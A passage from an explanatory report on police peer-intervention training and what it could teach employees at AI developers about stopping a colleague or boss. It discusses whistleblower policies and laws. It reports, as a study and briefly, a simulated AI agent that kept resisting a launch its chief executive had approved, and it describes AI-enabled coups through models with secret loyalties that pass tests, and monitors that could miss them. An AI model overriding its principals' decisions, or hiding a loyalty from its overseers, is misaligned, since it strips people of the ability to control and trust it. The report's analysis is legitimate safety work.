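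Lane asked whether they should roll Floyd onto his side, and Chauvin said no. Lane then said he was worried about "excited delirium", a now widely rejected diagnosis that police training used for extreme agitation. Chauvin dismissed that too. After Floyd had gone quiet, Lane asked again about rolling him over. Kueng felt for a pulse and said he couldn't find one. Chauvin kept kneeling for roughly two more minutes, and none of the other three officers moved him.

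| PACT step | What Lane did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Asked whether to roll Floyd onto his side | Nothing, as a first attempt |
| Alert | Said he was worried about excited delirium | He didn't mention Chauvin's knee or ask Chauvin to move |
| Challenge | Did not attempt it | "He has no pulse. Get off him now, or I'll pull you off." |
| Take action | Did not attempt it | Pulling Chauvin away and rolling Floyd over |

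Lane's last question was another probe, so he went back to the mildest step just as the danger became extreme. If he had followed Georgetown's newer slides, he would have skipped the questions.

Lane had overcome most of the obstacles that keep bystanders passive. He noticed that Floyd was in trouble, suspected that the position was dangerous and suggested the right remedy. An off-duty firefighter in the crowd was also demanding that the officers check for a pulse, so the officers did not lack information. Lane went no further because someone he was used to obeying told him no.

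When Kueng couldn't find a pulse, Lane had a much stronger argument for turning Floyd over, and a possible ally. If Lane had asked Kueng to help, Chauvin would have had to resist two officers at once. But Kueng would have been defying the man who had just trained him.

A junior officer sometimes has good reason to defer, as the criminologist David Klinger points out in PBS's *Tyre Nichols killing show officers still fail to intervene against misconduct*. One officer may see a weapon that another can't, and stepping in at the wrong moment could endanger everyone at the scene. That might justify trusting a veteran for the first few seconds of a struggle, but it can't justify holding down a handcuffed man who has stopped moving.

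ABLE did not exist when Floyd died, so his murder was not a test of the course. PACT would have given Lane something to say after the first refusal, and practice might have made him more ready to say it. But Chauvin was calm and had rejected Lane's concern after hearing it more than once, so a friendly word was less likely to stop him than it might be with an officer in a rage. Somebody would probably have had to move him physically, which is the hardest part of an intervention to rehearse in a classroom and even harder to do to a training officer.

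Federal and state courts convicted all three of the other officers. The sentences ran at the same time.

| Officer | Federal convictions (2022) | Federal sentence | State sentence for aiding manslaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | Denying Floyd medical care | 2½ years | 3 years |
| Kueng | Denying Floyd medical care and failing to intervene | 3 years | 3½ years |
| Thao | Denying Floyd medical care and failing to intervene | 3½ years | 4¾ years |

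Prosecutors never charged Lane with failing to intervene. His questions may have helped him avoid that charge, but they did not protect Floyd. Chauvin is serving more than 20 years for the murder and was still seeking a new trial in July 2026, according to WRGA's *Former cop Derek Chauvin appeals judge’s rejection of bid for new trial* (2026).

### The killing of Tyre Nichols

On January 7, 2023, Memphis police stopped Tyre Nichols, 29, supposedly for reckless driving. Officers tackled him, shocked him with a Taser and pepper-sprayed him. He ran, and when they caught him near his mother's house, they held him while kicking and punching him and hitting him with a baton. He died three days later.

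Prosecutors charged five officers, all from the street-crime unit SCORPION, but Reason's *Why Did Other Cops Fail To Stop the Lethal Assault* reports that at least eight Memphis officers were at the first scene. After Nichols ran, a camera recorded one of them saying he hoped the others would "stomp his ass". Nobody present stepped in during the thirteen minutes between the stop and the radio report that Nichols was in custody.

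That remark was a warning, and the officers who heard it had a little time to act. A colleague could have responded to it, or called a supervisor to the place where the others were chasing Nichols. But the officers who would beat him were already somewhere else, and a role play with one angry partner doesn't prepare anyone for that situation.

Memphis police policy required any officer who saw a colleague abusing someone to "take reasonable action to intervene". In *Evaluating and Comparing the Memphis Police Department's Use of Force Policies*, the Stanford Center for Racial Justice judged that this part of the policy compared well with its own model policy. The department cited the duty to intervene when it fired the five officers.

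The five had also learned about the duty in training. Lieutenant Larnce Wright, who taught them, testified at their federal trial that an officer who sees a colleague using too much force must physically intervene or call a supervisor, according to ABC News' *Officers who beat Tyre Nichols didn't follow police training, lieutenant testifies*. But Memphis was not an ABLE agency, and Reason calls its officers' training on this point brief and pro forma. There is no sign that the five had taken EPIC or anything like it. Nichols' death is therefore evidence that a written rule and a short lesson are not enough, but it is little evidence about whether a full course would work.

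Calling a supervisor would not have been easy either. None was present during the beating, and the police chief, Cerelyn Davis, blamed a shortage of supervisors. The lieutenant in charge arrived afterwards and retired before the department could fire him, according to ABC News' *Opening statements are set in the trial of 3 ex-Memphis officers charged*. Joseph Giacalone, a former New York police sergeant, told PBS that a supervisor who turns up unannounced keeps officers from doing stupid things. A patrol officer who can't stop five colleagues may still be able to get a sergeant to come, but only if one is available.

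After the beating, Nichols sat slumped against a car, and more than 20 minutes passed before anyone gave him medical attention. An officer could have helped him without grabbing or contradicting a colleague, but doing so might have drawn attention to how badly he was hurt. Prosecutors charged all five officers with conspiring to cover up the assault. Officers who take part in a beating together all have a reason to keep one another quiet.

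### Was Memphis one bad unit?

The city disbanded SCORPION within weeks, but federal investigators thought the problems went far beyond the unit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Memphis Police Department and the City of Memphis* (2024) reported that officers regularly used force to punish people who didn't obey at once, including people already in handcuffs. Supervisors failed to identify or investigate misconduct.

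The city had also given officers many chances to misbehave by telling specialized units and patrol officers to flood neighborhoods with traffic stops. Officers reported 866,164 stops from January 2018 to August 2023, in a city of about 630,000 people. The department formed SCORPION in 2021 by expanding earlier teams that did the same kind of work, and the unit operated independently of the local precincts.

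The investigators did not examine Nichols' death, and the Justice Department withdrew the findings in May 2025 under a new administration, so no court has tested them. If the findings are right, a Memphis officer who objected to an unlawful stop would have been opposing the city's crime strategy as well as his partner. Peer intervention might have kept an officer from kicking someone, but it could not have changed how many drivers the department wanted its officers to stop.

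### Where the Nichols prosecutions stand

Two of the five officers, Emmitt Martin and Desmond Mills, pleaded guilty in federal court to using excessive force and conspiring to cover it up. The other three went to trial, and their convictions have since been thrown out.

- **Federal verdicts, October 2024:** The jury convicted Demetrius Haley on all four counts, though it found that his civil rights offenses had injured Nichols without causing his death. It convicted Tadarrius Bean and Justin Smith only of witness tampering and acquitted them of the civil rights charges, which covered both excessive force and failing to intervene.
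- **State verdicts, May 2025:** A jury acquitted Bean, Haley and Smith of everything, including second-degree murder, as Riordan (2025), in *3 former Memphis police officers found not guilty*, reported. Martin and Mills had pleaded guilty to state charges too, but Martin's deal was not yet final, according to Canti (2025), in *Exoficiales del Departamento de Policía de Memphis (MPD) declarados inocentes*.
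- **New federal trial, August 2025:** Judge Sheryl Lipman threw out the federal verdicts and ordered a new trial for the three men (PBS's *Judge orders new trial for 3 Memphis ex-officers convicted over fatal beating* (2025)).

Lipman's reason was possible bias by the trial judge, Mark Norris, and had nothing to do with the beating. Days after the federal verdict, somebody shot one of Norris's law clerks. According to a prosecutor, Norris later said he suspected that at least one defendant belonged to a gang responsible for the shooting. Norris disputes that account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States’ Motion to Dismiss Cross-Appeals* (2025) explains that Lipman found no actual bias and called Norris's rulings sound, but decided that the risk of bias was too high.

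The government appealed. Fleming reports in *New trial appeal in Nichols case still pending, cross-appeals denied* that by April 2026 the appeals court had dismissed the officers' own appeals but had not decided the government's. The delay also affects Martin and Mills, whose position Fleming describes as limbo in *No timeline on appeal in Nichols federal case*.

In Minneapolis, officers went to prison for failing to act while a colleague killed someone, but in Memphis, prosecutors charged only the five officers they accused of taking part in a beating. Several others lost their jobs, but a Memphis officer could still reasonably conclude that he is unlikely to go to prison for watching a beating.

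### Have officers stopped a superior?

In the clearest documented case, a much younger officer in Sunrise, Florida, pulled her sergeant away from a handcuffed man by his belt. PBS does not mention whether she had any peer-intervention training. The other cases of unusual courage happened before the programs or outside them, so some officers evidently intervene without a course. Cariol Horne stopped an officer in Buffalo in 2006, and Paul Noel corrected Vietnam veterans as a rookie, long before he wore an EPIC pin.

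The published examples from trained departments mostly involve people who are easier to stop than a superior or a whole unit. Sergeant Wilson in New Orleans stopped a deputy from another agency, and in Baltimore's training video a sergeant calms an officer below him. Baltimore Police Department's *ABLE* reports that officers have received awards for preventing misconduct by peers. Documented cases of trained officers stopping their own bosses are much harder to find. That may be because it seldom happens, or because a sergeant who took a quiet hint doesn't want to tell anyone.

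The Sunrise video shows that a junior officer can stop a sergeant in a few seconds, but it doesn't show how often officers try or how often superiors ignore them. The public hears about successes when a camera was running or a department wants good publicity, and usually learns of failed attempts like Lane's only when somebody dies.

People inside the programs disagree about how much the stories prove. Aronie told BINJ that there was "plenty of anecdotal evidence that it works". Lisa Kurtz, who oversaw EPIC in New Orleans and helped create ABLE, was more careful in NewsNation's *Police intervention training gains momentum after calls for reform*, acknowledging that the consent decree makes EPIC's effect hard to isolate.

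### Can one dissenter change a group?

Critics think the programs treat the wrong problem. Nesvet, the anthropologist who audited the New Orleans police, told BINJ that violence against poor people and minorities is "not an aberration" but what departments send officers to do, and that eight hours of EPIC training won't change it. He thinks the idea that training can transform a department is a fantasy that diverts attention from the people in charge and supports the theory that a few bad officers cause most of the harm.

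This argument is persuasive even if you don't accept all of Nesvet's account of policing. Promotions, assignments and what sergeants ignore teach officers every day what a department wants, and a yearly refresher has little influence by comparison. Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a think tank, doesn't oppose training, but he told PBS that having a policy is very different from overcoming a culture.

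Defenders reply that culture is partly what colleagues do in front of one another. The psychologist Catherine Sanderson told BINJ that people can change the norms of any group, even a police department with a strong tradition of hiding misconduct. Staub's research suggests that fear holds bystanders back less once one person acts. Georgetown Law says each intervention changes the culture a little, which makes the next one easier.

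Experiments give this reply some support. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, participants conformed only about a quarter as often.

Milgram's shock experiments are more relevant because the person in charge was ordering the harm. When two peers openly refused to continue, full obedience fell to 10 percent, from about 65 percent in the basic version. But Milgram's participants had two people's example to follow, and neither his participants nor Asch's had to work with the group the next day.

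In the 1970s, the sociologist Mark Granovetter developed a simple model that shows when one dissenter would be enough. Suppose five officers are watching a beating. One will object unprompted, another will object if one person already has, and the other three will object once two, three and four people have, respectively. All five end up objecting. Without the first officer, nobody objects, although the other four are as willing as before. If a course can turn one silent officer in such a group into a first objector, it can stop the beating.

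Now suppose each of the five will object only after two others have. If training persuades just one of them to speak up regardless, he will stand alone and the beating will go on, but if it persuades two, the other three will join them. This is a good reason to train whole squads and to teach officers to find an ally before they confront a group.

So the dispute depends largely on what officers privately think and how many others they need to see object before they will. The Mollen Commission's account of honest officers who silently despised their corrupt colleagues supports the defenders. The critics can answer that the members of a unit like SCORPION are not a random sample of the force, because commanders choose them, some may volunteer because they like the unit's methods, and those who object can transfer out. Those who remain would be the least likely to join a dissenter.

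Body-camera footage could help settle this if reviewers recorded who outranked whom and what everyone else did. The defenders' case would be stronger if junior officers in trained squads stopped superiors more often than junior officers in untrained squads did, and if other officers tended to join in after the first objection. Whether the officers who intervened were still in the same squad a year later would also matter.

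The critics' claim is about commanders, so it needs a different test. Researchers could compare aggressive units that took the full course under the same leadership with similar units that got a new commander but no course. If unlawful force fell only in the units with new commanders, a city with a unit like SCORPION should replace its leaders before paying for more training.

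## What can an employee of an AI developer do today to stop a colleague or a boss?

The most serious wrongdoing at an AI developer could come from the people in charge, and peer intervention is weakest against orders from the top. An employee who sees such wrongdoing today can object, refuse to help or report it. Company policies and several laws protect people who report, though often only certain employees who report certain kinds of harm. They offer much less to someone who wants to stop a boss before the harm is done.

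### What an insider might be placed to stop

An insider is an employee or contractor of an AI developer who can see, help or obstruct what the company does with its models, the trained systems behind products such as ChatGPT.

An employee might see a manager skip a required safety test. Before releasing a powerful model, developers test whether it could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. The leading companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they will test for and the precautions they will take. Suppose Mehta, an engineer, needs another week to finish one of these tests, but her director tells the team to skip it and launch the model tomorrow.

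An employee may also see a colleague mislead the public or a regulator, perhaps by leaving a bad result out of a safety report. Such a report usually passes through several people over days or weeks, so they have more time to object than a police officer who sees a colleague beating someone. But each person may see only part of the report and assume someone else has checked the rest.

The most serious possibility is that someone secretly makes a model serve one person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to do so. A model with a secret loyalty would behave normally in tests while working for the person it is loyal to. If the company then used that model to help build the next one, it could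 pass the loyalty on.

They see employees as part of a check that has always limited people who want to seize power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and other workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove that dependence, including inside an AI company. A chief executive who needs engineers to make an AI system secretly loyal to him or her has to trust all of them to keep quiet. If AI systems do the engineering, the executive may not need anyone's help.

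Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a future risk from AI systems that outperform the best human experts. If they are right, insiders have the most power to prevent this harm while companies still need people to do the work.

### OpenAI's two kinds of concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. They can raise concerns with a manager, HR, Legal or Compliance, or use an anonymous Integrity Line that lets Compliance reply without learning who they are. OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith or refuses to take part in misconduct.

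The protection for refusing is the most useful part for someone who wants to stop a harm. If the director needs Mehta to sign off on the launch, she can decline, and her refusal may delay it, though it may achieve nothing if he can get the signature from somebody else.

OpenAI handles misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct includes intentional violations of its AI safety policies. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns credible allegations to an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. Safety concerns include failures to follow its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Compliance staff review these with experts to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can pass a concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board, but OpenAI says this review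 is not a formal investigation.

The skipped test is misconduct if the director knowingly broke the rules, but may be only a safety concern if he misread them, and Mehta may have no way of knowing which. If senior leaders knew about the missing test and approved the launch anyway, the review could end there. An acknowledgment within two business days would come too late to stop a launch tomorrow, though it is quick for an office complaint.

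OpenAI also asks employees who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was made with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. This is sensible for most disagreements, since a company could hardly function if everyone who lost an argument filed a report. But good intent is a poor test of a safety decision, because a well-meaning director can still release a dangerous model.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders, had sent OpenAI criticisms of its previous policy. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive from any leading AI company and finds that it significantly or partly addresses eight of 13 recommendations. But employees have no stated right to appeal, and it is unclear how independent Compliance is from executives. The ban on retaliation may not be enforceable beyond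 existing law, because American technology companies typically reserve the right to dismiss employees at will.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has published a narrower policy, for reporting violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI found that the first published version seemed to cover outside research partners and evaluators as well as employees and board members. Anthropic told the nonprofit Future of Life Institute that it expanded the policy in February 2026 and now lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help someone like Mehta, who may want advice before accusing her director. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic handles other violations of law and company rules under a broader, unpublished internal policy.

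Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for employees: an anonymous line for violations of the safety framework, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an emergency system for potentially harmful uses of its services. The emergency system comes closest to letting employees stop harm in progress, but it seems better suited to handling a customer who misuses a model than an executive who gives a bad order.

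A channel for reporting broken rules also depends on what the rules require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. If executives remove a requirement before it applies, an employee can still object, but she has no violation to report.

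Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's Code of Conduct tells employees with a concern to contact their manager, HR, the ethics office or a helpline. To complain about the chief executive or other top executives, they can also mail a letter to the board's audit committee at the headquarters of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet opens the helpline to temporary staff, vendors, contractors and interns, and accepts anonymous reports.

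Google DeepMind described much stronger protections than OpenAI's in a survey published as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It said its internal policies cover violations of its safety framework, pressure to suppress safety concerns, and misleading statements to regulators or the public. It also said that a person who makes a report may go to a regulator if the company misses its deadlines for handling it. Outsiders can't check these commitments against the policies themselves.

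OpenAI did not indicate in the 2025 or 2026 survey that its policy explicitly covers conduct that misleads outsiders about AI capabilities. Lying to a regulator would often be illegal and so count as misconduct anyway, but a misleading blog post about a model's safety is less certain to count.

The Future of Life Institute also scored each company on whether employees have a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. OpenAI and Google got 10 out of 10 and Anthropic got 0, but a zero may just mean that the institute found no information. Individual scores also need some caution because the institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it.

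### What the law protects

Mehta's legal position depends on where she works, what her job is and what she reports.

| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a violation of the law | Ban on retaliation; an employee who sues and wins can recover attorney's fees |
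| New York's general whistleblower law | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Conduct they reasonably believe is illegal or seriously endangers public health or safety | Ban on retaliation; courts can order reinstatement and back pay |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers and others | Breaches of EU law in the areas it covers, including the AI Act | Ban on retaliation, with remedies under each country's law |
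| Proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and contractors | AI security flaws and violations | None unless Congress passes it; the bill provides for reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, is the most specific to AI. It protects employees whose job involves certain safety risks, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Mehta runs safety tests, so she should qualify. A contractor, or a colleague in sales who overhears the director's order, may not. According to AIWI, OpenAI opens its anonymous channel to everyone, and AIWI suggests that other companies do the same.

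The law sets a high threshold for danger. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that endangers 50 lives or could cause $1 billion in damage, according to *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers* (Booth, 2025). An engineer who finds that a model can help make a biological weapon could probably meet that threshold. An engineer who discovers that the chief executive has given a model a secret loyalty would have more difficulty, because the definition is based on deaths and financial damage, and the plot may not have hurt anyone yet.

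Employees can also report violations of SB 53 itself, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If that framework includes the test Mehta's director wants to skip, Mehta can report the violation without having to predict a catastrophe.

Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), companies must notify employees of their rights every year, give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and send quarterly summaries to officers and directors. AIWI found no mention of these duties in OpenAI's policy, although the company may carry them out anyway. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but credits it with protecting internal reports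 and reminding employees of their rights.

That protection matters because a major federal law, the Dodd-Frank Act, lacks it. The act protects people who report securities violations, but AIWI warns that it does not cover those who complain only to their own company. The Supreme Court ruled that whistleblowers must also have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission to be covered. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add federal protection for AI employees, but it was still a bill when AIWI reviewed it in January 2026.

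New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, regulates the largest AI developers but has no whistleblower section like California's. Insiders there must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who object to illegal or dangerous conduct or refuse to take part in it, as well as those who report it. Protection for objecting or refusing is more useful to someone trying to stop a boss than a right to report him afterwards.

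The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports of AI Act violations since November 2025. According to the country appendix to OpenAI's policy, EU law may also protect people who go public, but only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report. An engineer in Dublin would therefore usually be safer contacting a regulator than a journalist.

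### Who can actually stop the launch?

All of these laws would help Mehta report her director, but none gives her the authority to halt the launch, and SB 53 doesn't require her to try. OpenAI's policy is also about reporting. The company asks staff to raise concerns and expects managers to pass them on promptly.

The Future of Life Institute assessed whistleblowing policies on 29 points, including confidentiality, deadlines and protection for investigators. None of the points covers whether an employee can pause a test, a launch or a training run. One covers training, and Meta scored 10 on it while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 0. Meta's score is for training in how to use the reporting system, not for practicing what to say to a director who wants to skip a test. OpenAI's policy includes no instruction in how to stop a colleague.

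Even specialized safety bodies may lack the final say. The institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. An ordinary engineer is unlikely to have authority that these groups lack.

An employee may have the technical ability to stop a launch, for example by locking her director out of a system. But OpenAI's list of misconduct includes improper system access and bypassing access controls, so she could lose her job for it. Such rules make sense because an employee who can block a launch she thinks is unsafe can also block one out of spite, and a saboteur could claim to be preventing harm.

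Automatic monitoring might catch some wrongdoing that colleagues miss. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses an AI model to review the work of its internal coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. The model checks for actions that may go against the user's intentions or break the company's security or compliance rules. If an executive told an agent to plant a secret loyalty, the agent would be doing what its user wanted, so only the check for rule violations could catch it. Someone would then have to receive the alert and be willing to act against the executive.

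For now, Mehta's best chance is probably to refuse to sign off and quickly find someone who outranks her director and can delay the launch. She can also tell the director in writing which requirement he is about to break. This gives him a chance to reconsider and makes it harder for him to claim later that he didn't know.

### The safest advice takes time

Speaking to someone inside the company is usually the fastest way to stop a harm, but it may not be the safest for the employee. AIWI recommends that insiders consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. It also cites the National Whistleblower Center's advice to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers, who must act in the company's interest.

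AIWI supports this warning with research by Kohn and others, which found that more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws involved people who had reported internally. This doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier, because most employees may well take a problem to their own company first. If so, they would make up most of the cases even if going to a regulator were just as dangerous.

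Legal advice is still worth getting when an employee discovers a misleading report weeks before publication. If the launch is tomorrow, Mehta may have to choose between protecting herself and acting in time.

### Do staff speak up?

Some AI employees do report concerns, but nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. It has also reviewed six cases in which the whistleblower's identity is public. It says that in all six, the person tried internal channels before going outside the company, and the company eventually made some change. In one case, Google executives blocked a researcher from publishing work that her manager had approved, and she was pushed out. The dispute contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit.

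These cases show that insiders can change a company, though they sometimes lose their jobs for it. Like the best-known police cases, these can't show how often speaking up works, because quiet successes and failures rarely become public.

Recent disputes may also discourage employees from objecting. The Future of Life Institute reports that a DeepMind engineer has brought a claim in a British employment tribunal, alleging that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account. An arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta director, from promoting her memoir criticizing the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Neither case is about a skipped safety test, but employees deciding whether to object are likely to notice how companies treat their critics.

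Some employees have objected as a group. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "Right to Warn". They asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. Several signed anonymously. According to the Future of Life Institute, the letter followed resignations over safety at OpenAI and disputes over agreements that discouraged departing staff from criticizing the company. OpenAI had opened its anonymous Integrity Line that April, and it responded to the letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial.

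A public letter like this could encourage colleagues who thought they were the only ones worried. But its signers asked for better ways to raise concerns, and the letter is not evidence that anyone refused an order or stopped a colleague.

### Outside evaluators

Outsiders may catch problems that staff miss or are afraid to raise. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that they had outside groups test their models before release. OpenAI named government institutes in the United States and Britain, as well as private groups such as Apollo Research. Anthropic named the British institute. Both companies may review and redact what evaluators publish about those tests.

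OpenAI also described a longer pilot project with METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR regularly assesses the risks of models that can do AI research or escape human control.

Regular assessments could fill a gap in outside testing. In its answers for the 2026 index, OpenAI said that outside safety tests of its most capable public model had finished only after many OpenAI teams were using the model. An evaluator with continuing access might notice a problem during that internal use, and she doesn't need a promotion from the director she criticizes.

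But evaluators depend on the company for early access to its models, and they can't order Mehta's director to wait. If he goes ahead tomorrow, they may eventually be able to tell the public why he shouldn't have.

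## Which parts of the police model would carry over to AI developers?

A search turned up no published proposal to teach police-style peer intervention at AI companies, though one may exist. The comparison here is therefore this report's own, and no company has tested it. The police model should carry over best to ordinary shortcuts, such as when a team lead wants to skip a test. It is much less useful against an executive who intends to misuse a model.

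### What comes closest

Agile Ethics, a course for computer science and engineering students, is the training most like ABLE's role plays. Its creator, the Princeton lecturer Steven Kelts, describes it in the podcast interview *Ethics for Engineers with Steven Kelts*, from Pondering AI. Students act as a development team, and each gets a role, such as product manager or chief executive, with its own incentives. The team makes a choice that looks purely technical, discovers in a later round that the choice is harming someone, and has to respond quickly. In some games the chief executive reverses the team's decision.

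Kelts says the students became more aware of moral problems and perhaps less trusting of organizations, though this evidence comes from Kelts's own classes. Google has run similar workshops in which engineers argue about science-fiction cases, such as whether to release an alien orb that would make everyone happy.

These exercises mainly teach people to recognize a problem and discuss it. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a European training framework, does the same through exercises in which learners identify the central issue and name the ethical requirements in conflict. An engineer could do this perfectly and still not raise a problem with her boss.

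AIWI offers a free 60-minute online course for employees of the leading AI companies and people close to them. It covers why intelligent people explain their worries away, which reporting channels and legal protections exist, and what to document. The course prepares insiders to raise concerns, but its outline includes no practice in stopping a colleague.

*A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a class in which students consider what happens when they object to a task, their employer tells them to get on with it, they object again and the employer threatens to fire them. The teachers acknowledge that someone with a mortgage or a family may give in at that point.

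*What the pro-democracy movement knows about quitting*, a forum post by a political organizer, gives a more practical sequence in which AI employees can ask for the order in writing, take it to the legal department, document everything and refuse openly when the decision reaches them. The post draws on a 2024 study by Pinckney and Trilling of people inside institutions under elected governments that were eroding democracy. Refusing to cooperate succeeded 67 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for verbal protest.

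Those figures come from a small number of cases and show only a correlation. People may refuse mainly when they already expect to win, and an AI company is not a government. But the comparison suggests that a course for insiders should cover more than what to say.

### How an AI company differs from a patrol

Diaz could see the handcuffed man and the sergeant's raised hand, whereas Mehta sees an empty row in a table of test results. The people an unsafe model might hurt are strangers, and the harm may come months later or never. Kelts suggests reminding engineers of a particular user, such as their 14-year-old daughter. That could help with a consumer product, but the victim of a cyberattack that nobody has attempted is harder to picture.

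AI companies also split the work among many people. One engineer chooses the training data while another decides what the model should learn from it, and the danger may lie in the combination. Secrecy makes the danger even harder to see. University of Colorado Boulder's *Unethical Engineering* (2022) describes a team at the AI company Clarifai that worked in an office with paper over the windows. The chief executive assured them they were saving lives. Liz O'Sullivan and the rest of the team worked out from project documents that their client was the Defense Department, and the chief executive then confirmed that the software would probably go into autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan quit the next day. The team couldn't have intervened earlier because they didn't know what they were building.

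An insider can use her extra time to read the rules, check her facts and find an ally before she confronts anyone. Her boss can also use that time to move her to another project.

People at AI companies also disagree more about what counts as wrong. Almost everyone accepts that an officer shouldn't punch a man in handcuffs, but one of Kelts's role plays has no such obvious answer. Princeton University's *Learning to use computing skills, ethically* describes the scenario, in which a company has an imperfect app for detecting skin cancer. Launching it now could save thousands of lives but could also falsely reassure some people. A colleague who wants to launch is not necessarily reckless, so peer intervention needs a clearer trigger than "this seems unsafe". A broken rule or a false statement would be a better trigger to start with.

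Unlike Diaz with her sergeant, Mehta can't tell her boss that the law requires her to stop him, because employees of AI developers have no general legal duty to intervene. Her company could write such a duty into its policy, but its executives could later remove it.

Employees also have a financial reason to stay quiet. Much of their pay may be in company stock that they receive in stages, and Kelts observes that someone may care more about the next installment than about raising a concern. An objection that delays a launch might also lower the value of her colleagues' stock as well as her own.

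The last difference, which could make the whole approach obsolete, is that employees have less leverage as AI agents do more of the work of building models. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that a few committed employees can influence a model because building one takes many people, though perhaps no single employee could stop a release. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘This is AI out of control’* (2026) describes a simulation in which an AI agent itself kept resisting a launch that a fictional chief executive had approved. A company can hardly rely on that as a safeguard, so people still need to see what the agents are doing.

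### Scripts, permission and practice

PACT needs little change for use in an office. Its four steps give a nervous employee something to say first and then something firmer. Kelts suggests opening with "I have concerns about this," which would serve as a probe.

In an office, people can easily ignore a polite question. A manager can reply "good point" to a comment in a launch document and carry on, and an employee may believe that writing a careful message counts as intervening. Anyone who raises a challenge should therefore say what has to change, who must decide and by when.

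Advance permission to object would also carry over. A director could promise beforehand to answer any objection about a required test before approving a launch, and could open each launch review by asking the most junior engineer what is missing. Georgetown Law requires police leaders to send officers regular reminders, and an AI company should do the same, because people will doubt a promise they heard once at a training day.

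People who are allowed to intervene also need time to do it. Aronie and Lopez advise police departments to look for safe ways to slow events down, so that colleagues have more chance to step in. An AI company could finish its safety report two working days before a launch and let everyone named in it read the final version. If a manager rewrote a bad result, the people who had produced it would then see the change while they could still object before the launch.

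Kelts warns that a boss may tell engineers to leave a problem to the ethics review board. Each engineer then has an official excuse to stop thinking about it, which is a form of diffusion of responsibility. A company that creates a special safety committee could make this worse unless engineers still have to tell the committee what they know.

Practice in being stopped by a subordinate may be the most valuable part to copy, and the easiest for executives to avoid. In a company version, a director would announce that a test can wait, and a junior engineer would object. They would then swap roles, so that the director has to contradict someone who, in the exercise, controls her pay. The exercise fails if directors send their deputies, or if they accept objections in class but react irritably to them a week before a launch.

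How leaders respond probably affects whether people speak up again. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of people who work in software, found that those who shared ethical concerns with senior colleagues more often were also more likely to think such discussions changed the product. The study suggests that being ignored may teach people to keep quiet, but the correlation could also arise because people with more influence speak up more.

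### Loyalty, retaliation and silence

Police instructors tell officers that a loyal partner saves a colleague's career. An AI company could teach that a loyal engineer stops her team lead from signing a false safety report. This message should appeal to people who like their colleagues and don't want to inform on them.

But staff may also feel loyal to the company's mission. If they believe their company is more careful than its rivals, they can persuade themselves that skipping a test serves safety by keeping the company ahead. Instructors would have to address that argument. They should also be careful with the word "loyalty", since an executive who wants a model to secretly serve him may appeal to loyalty too.

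An AI company that copied ABLE's ban on retaliation would need to look for subtle penalties against employees who object, such as a smaller stock grant, a dull project or exclusion from meetings. Someone outside an objector's chain of command could compare her pay, ratings and assignments with her teammates' six months and one year after she objected.

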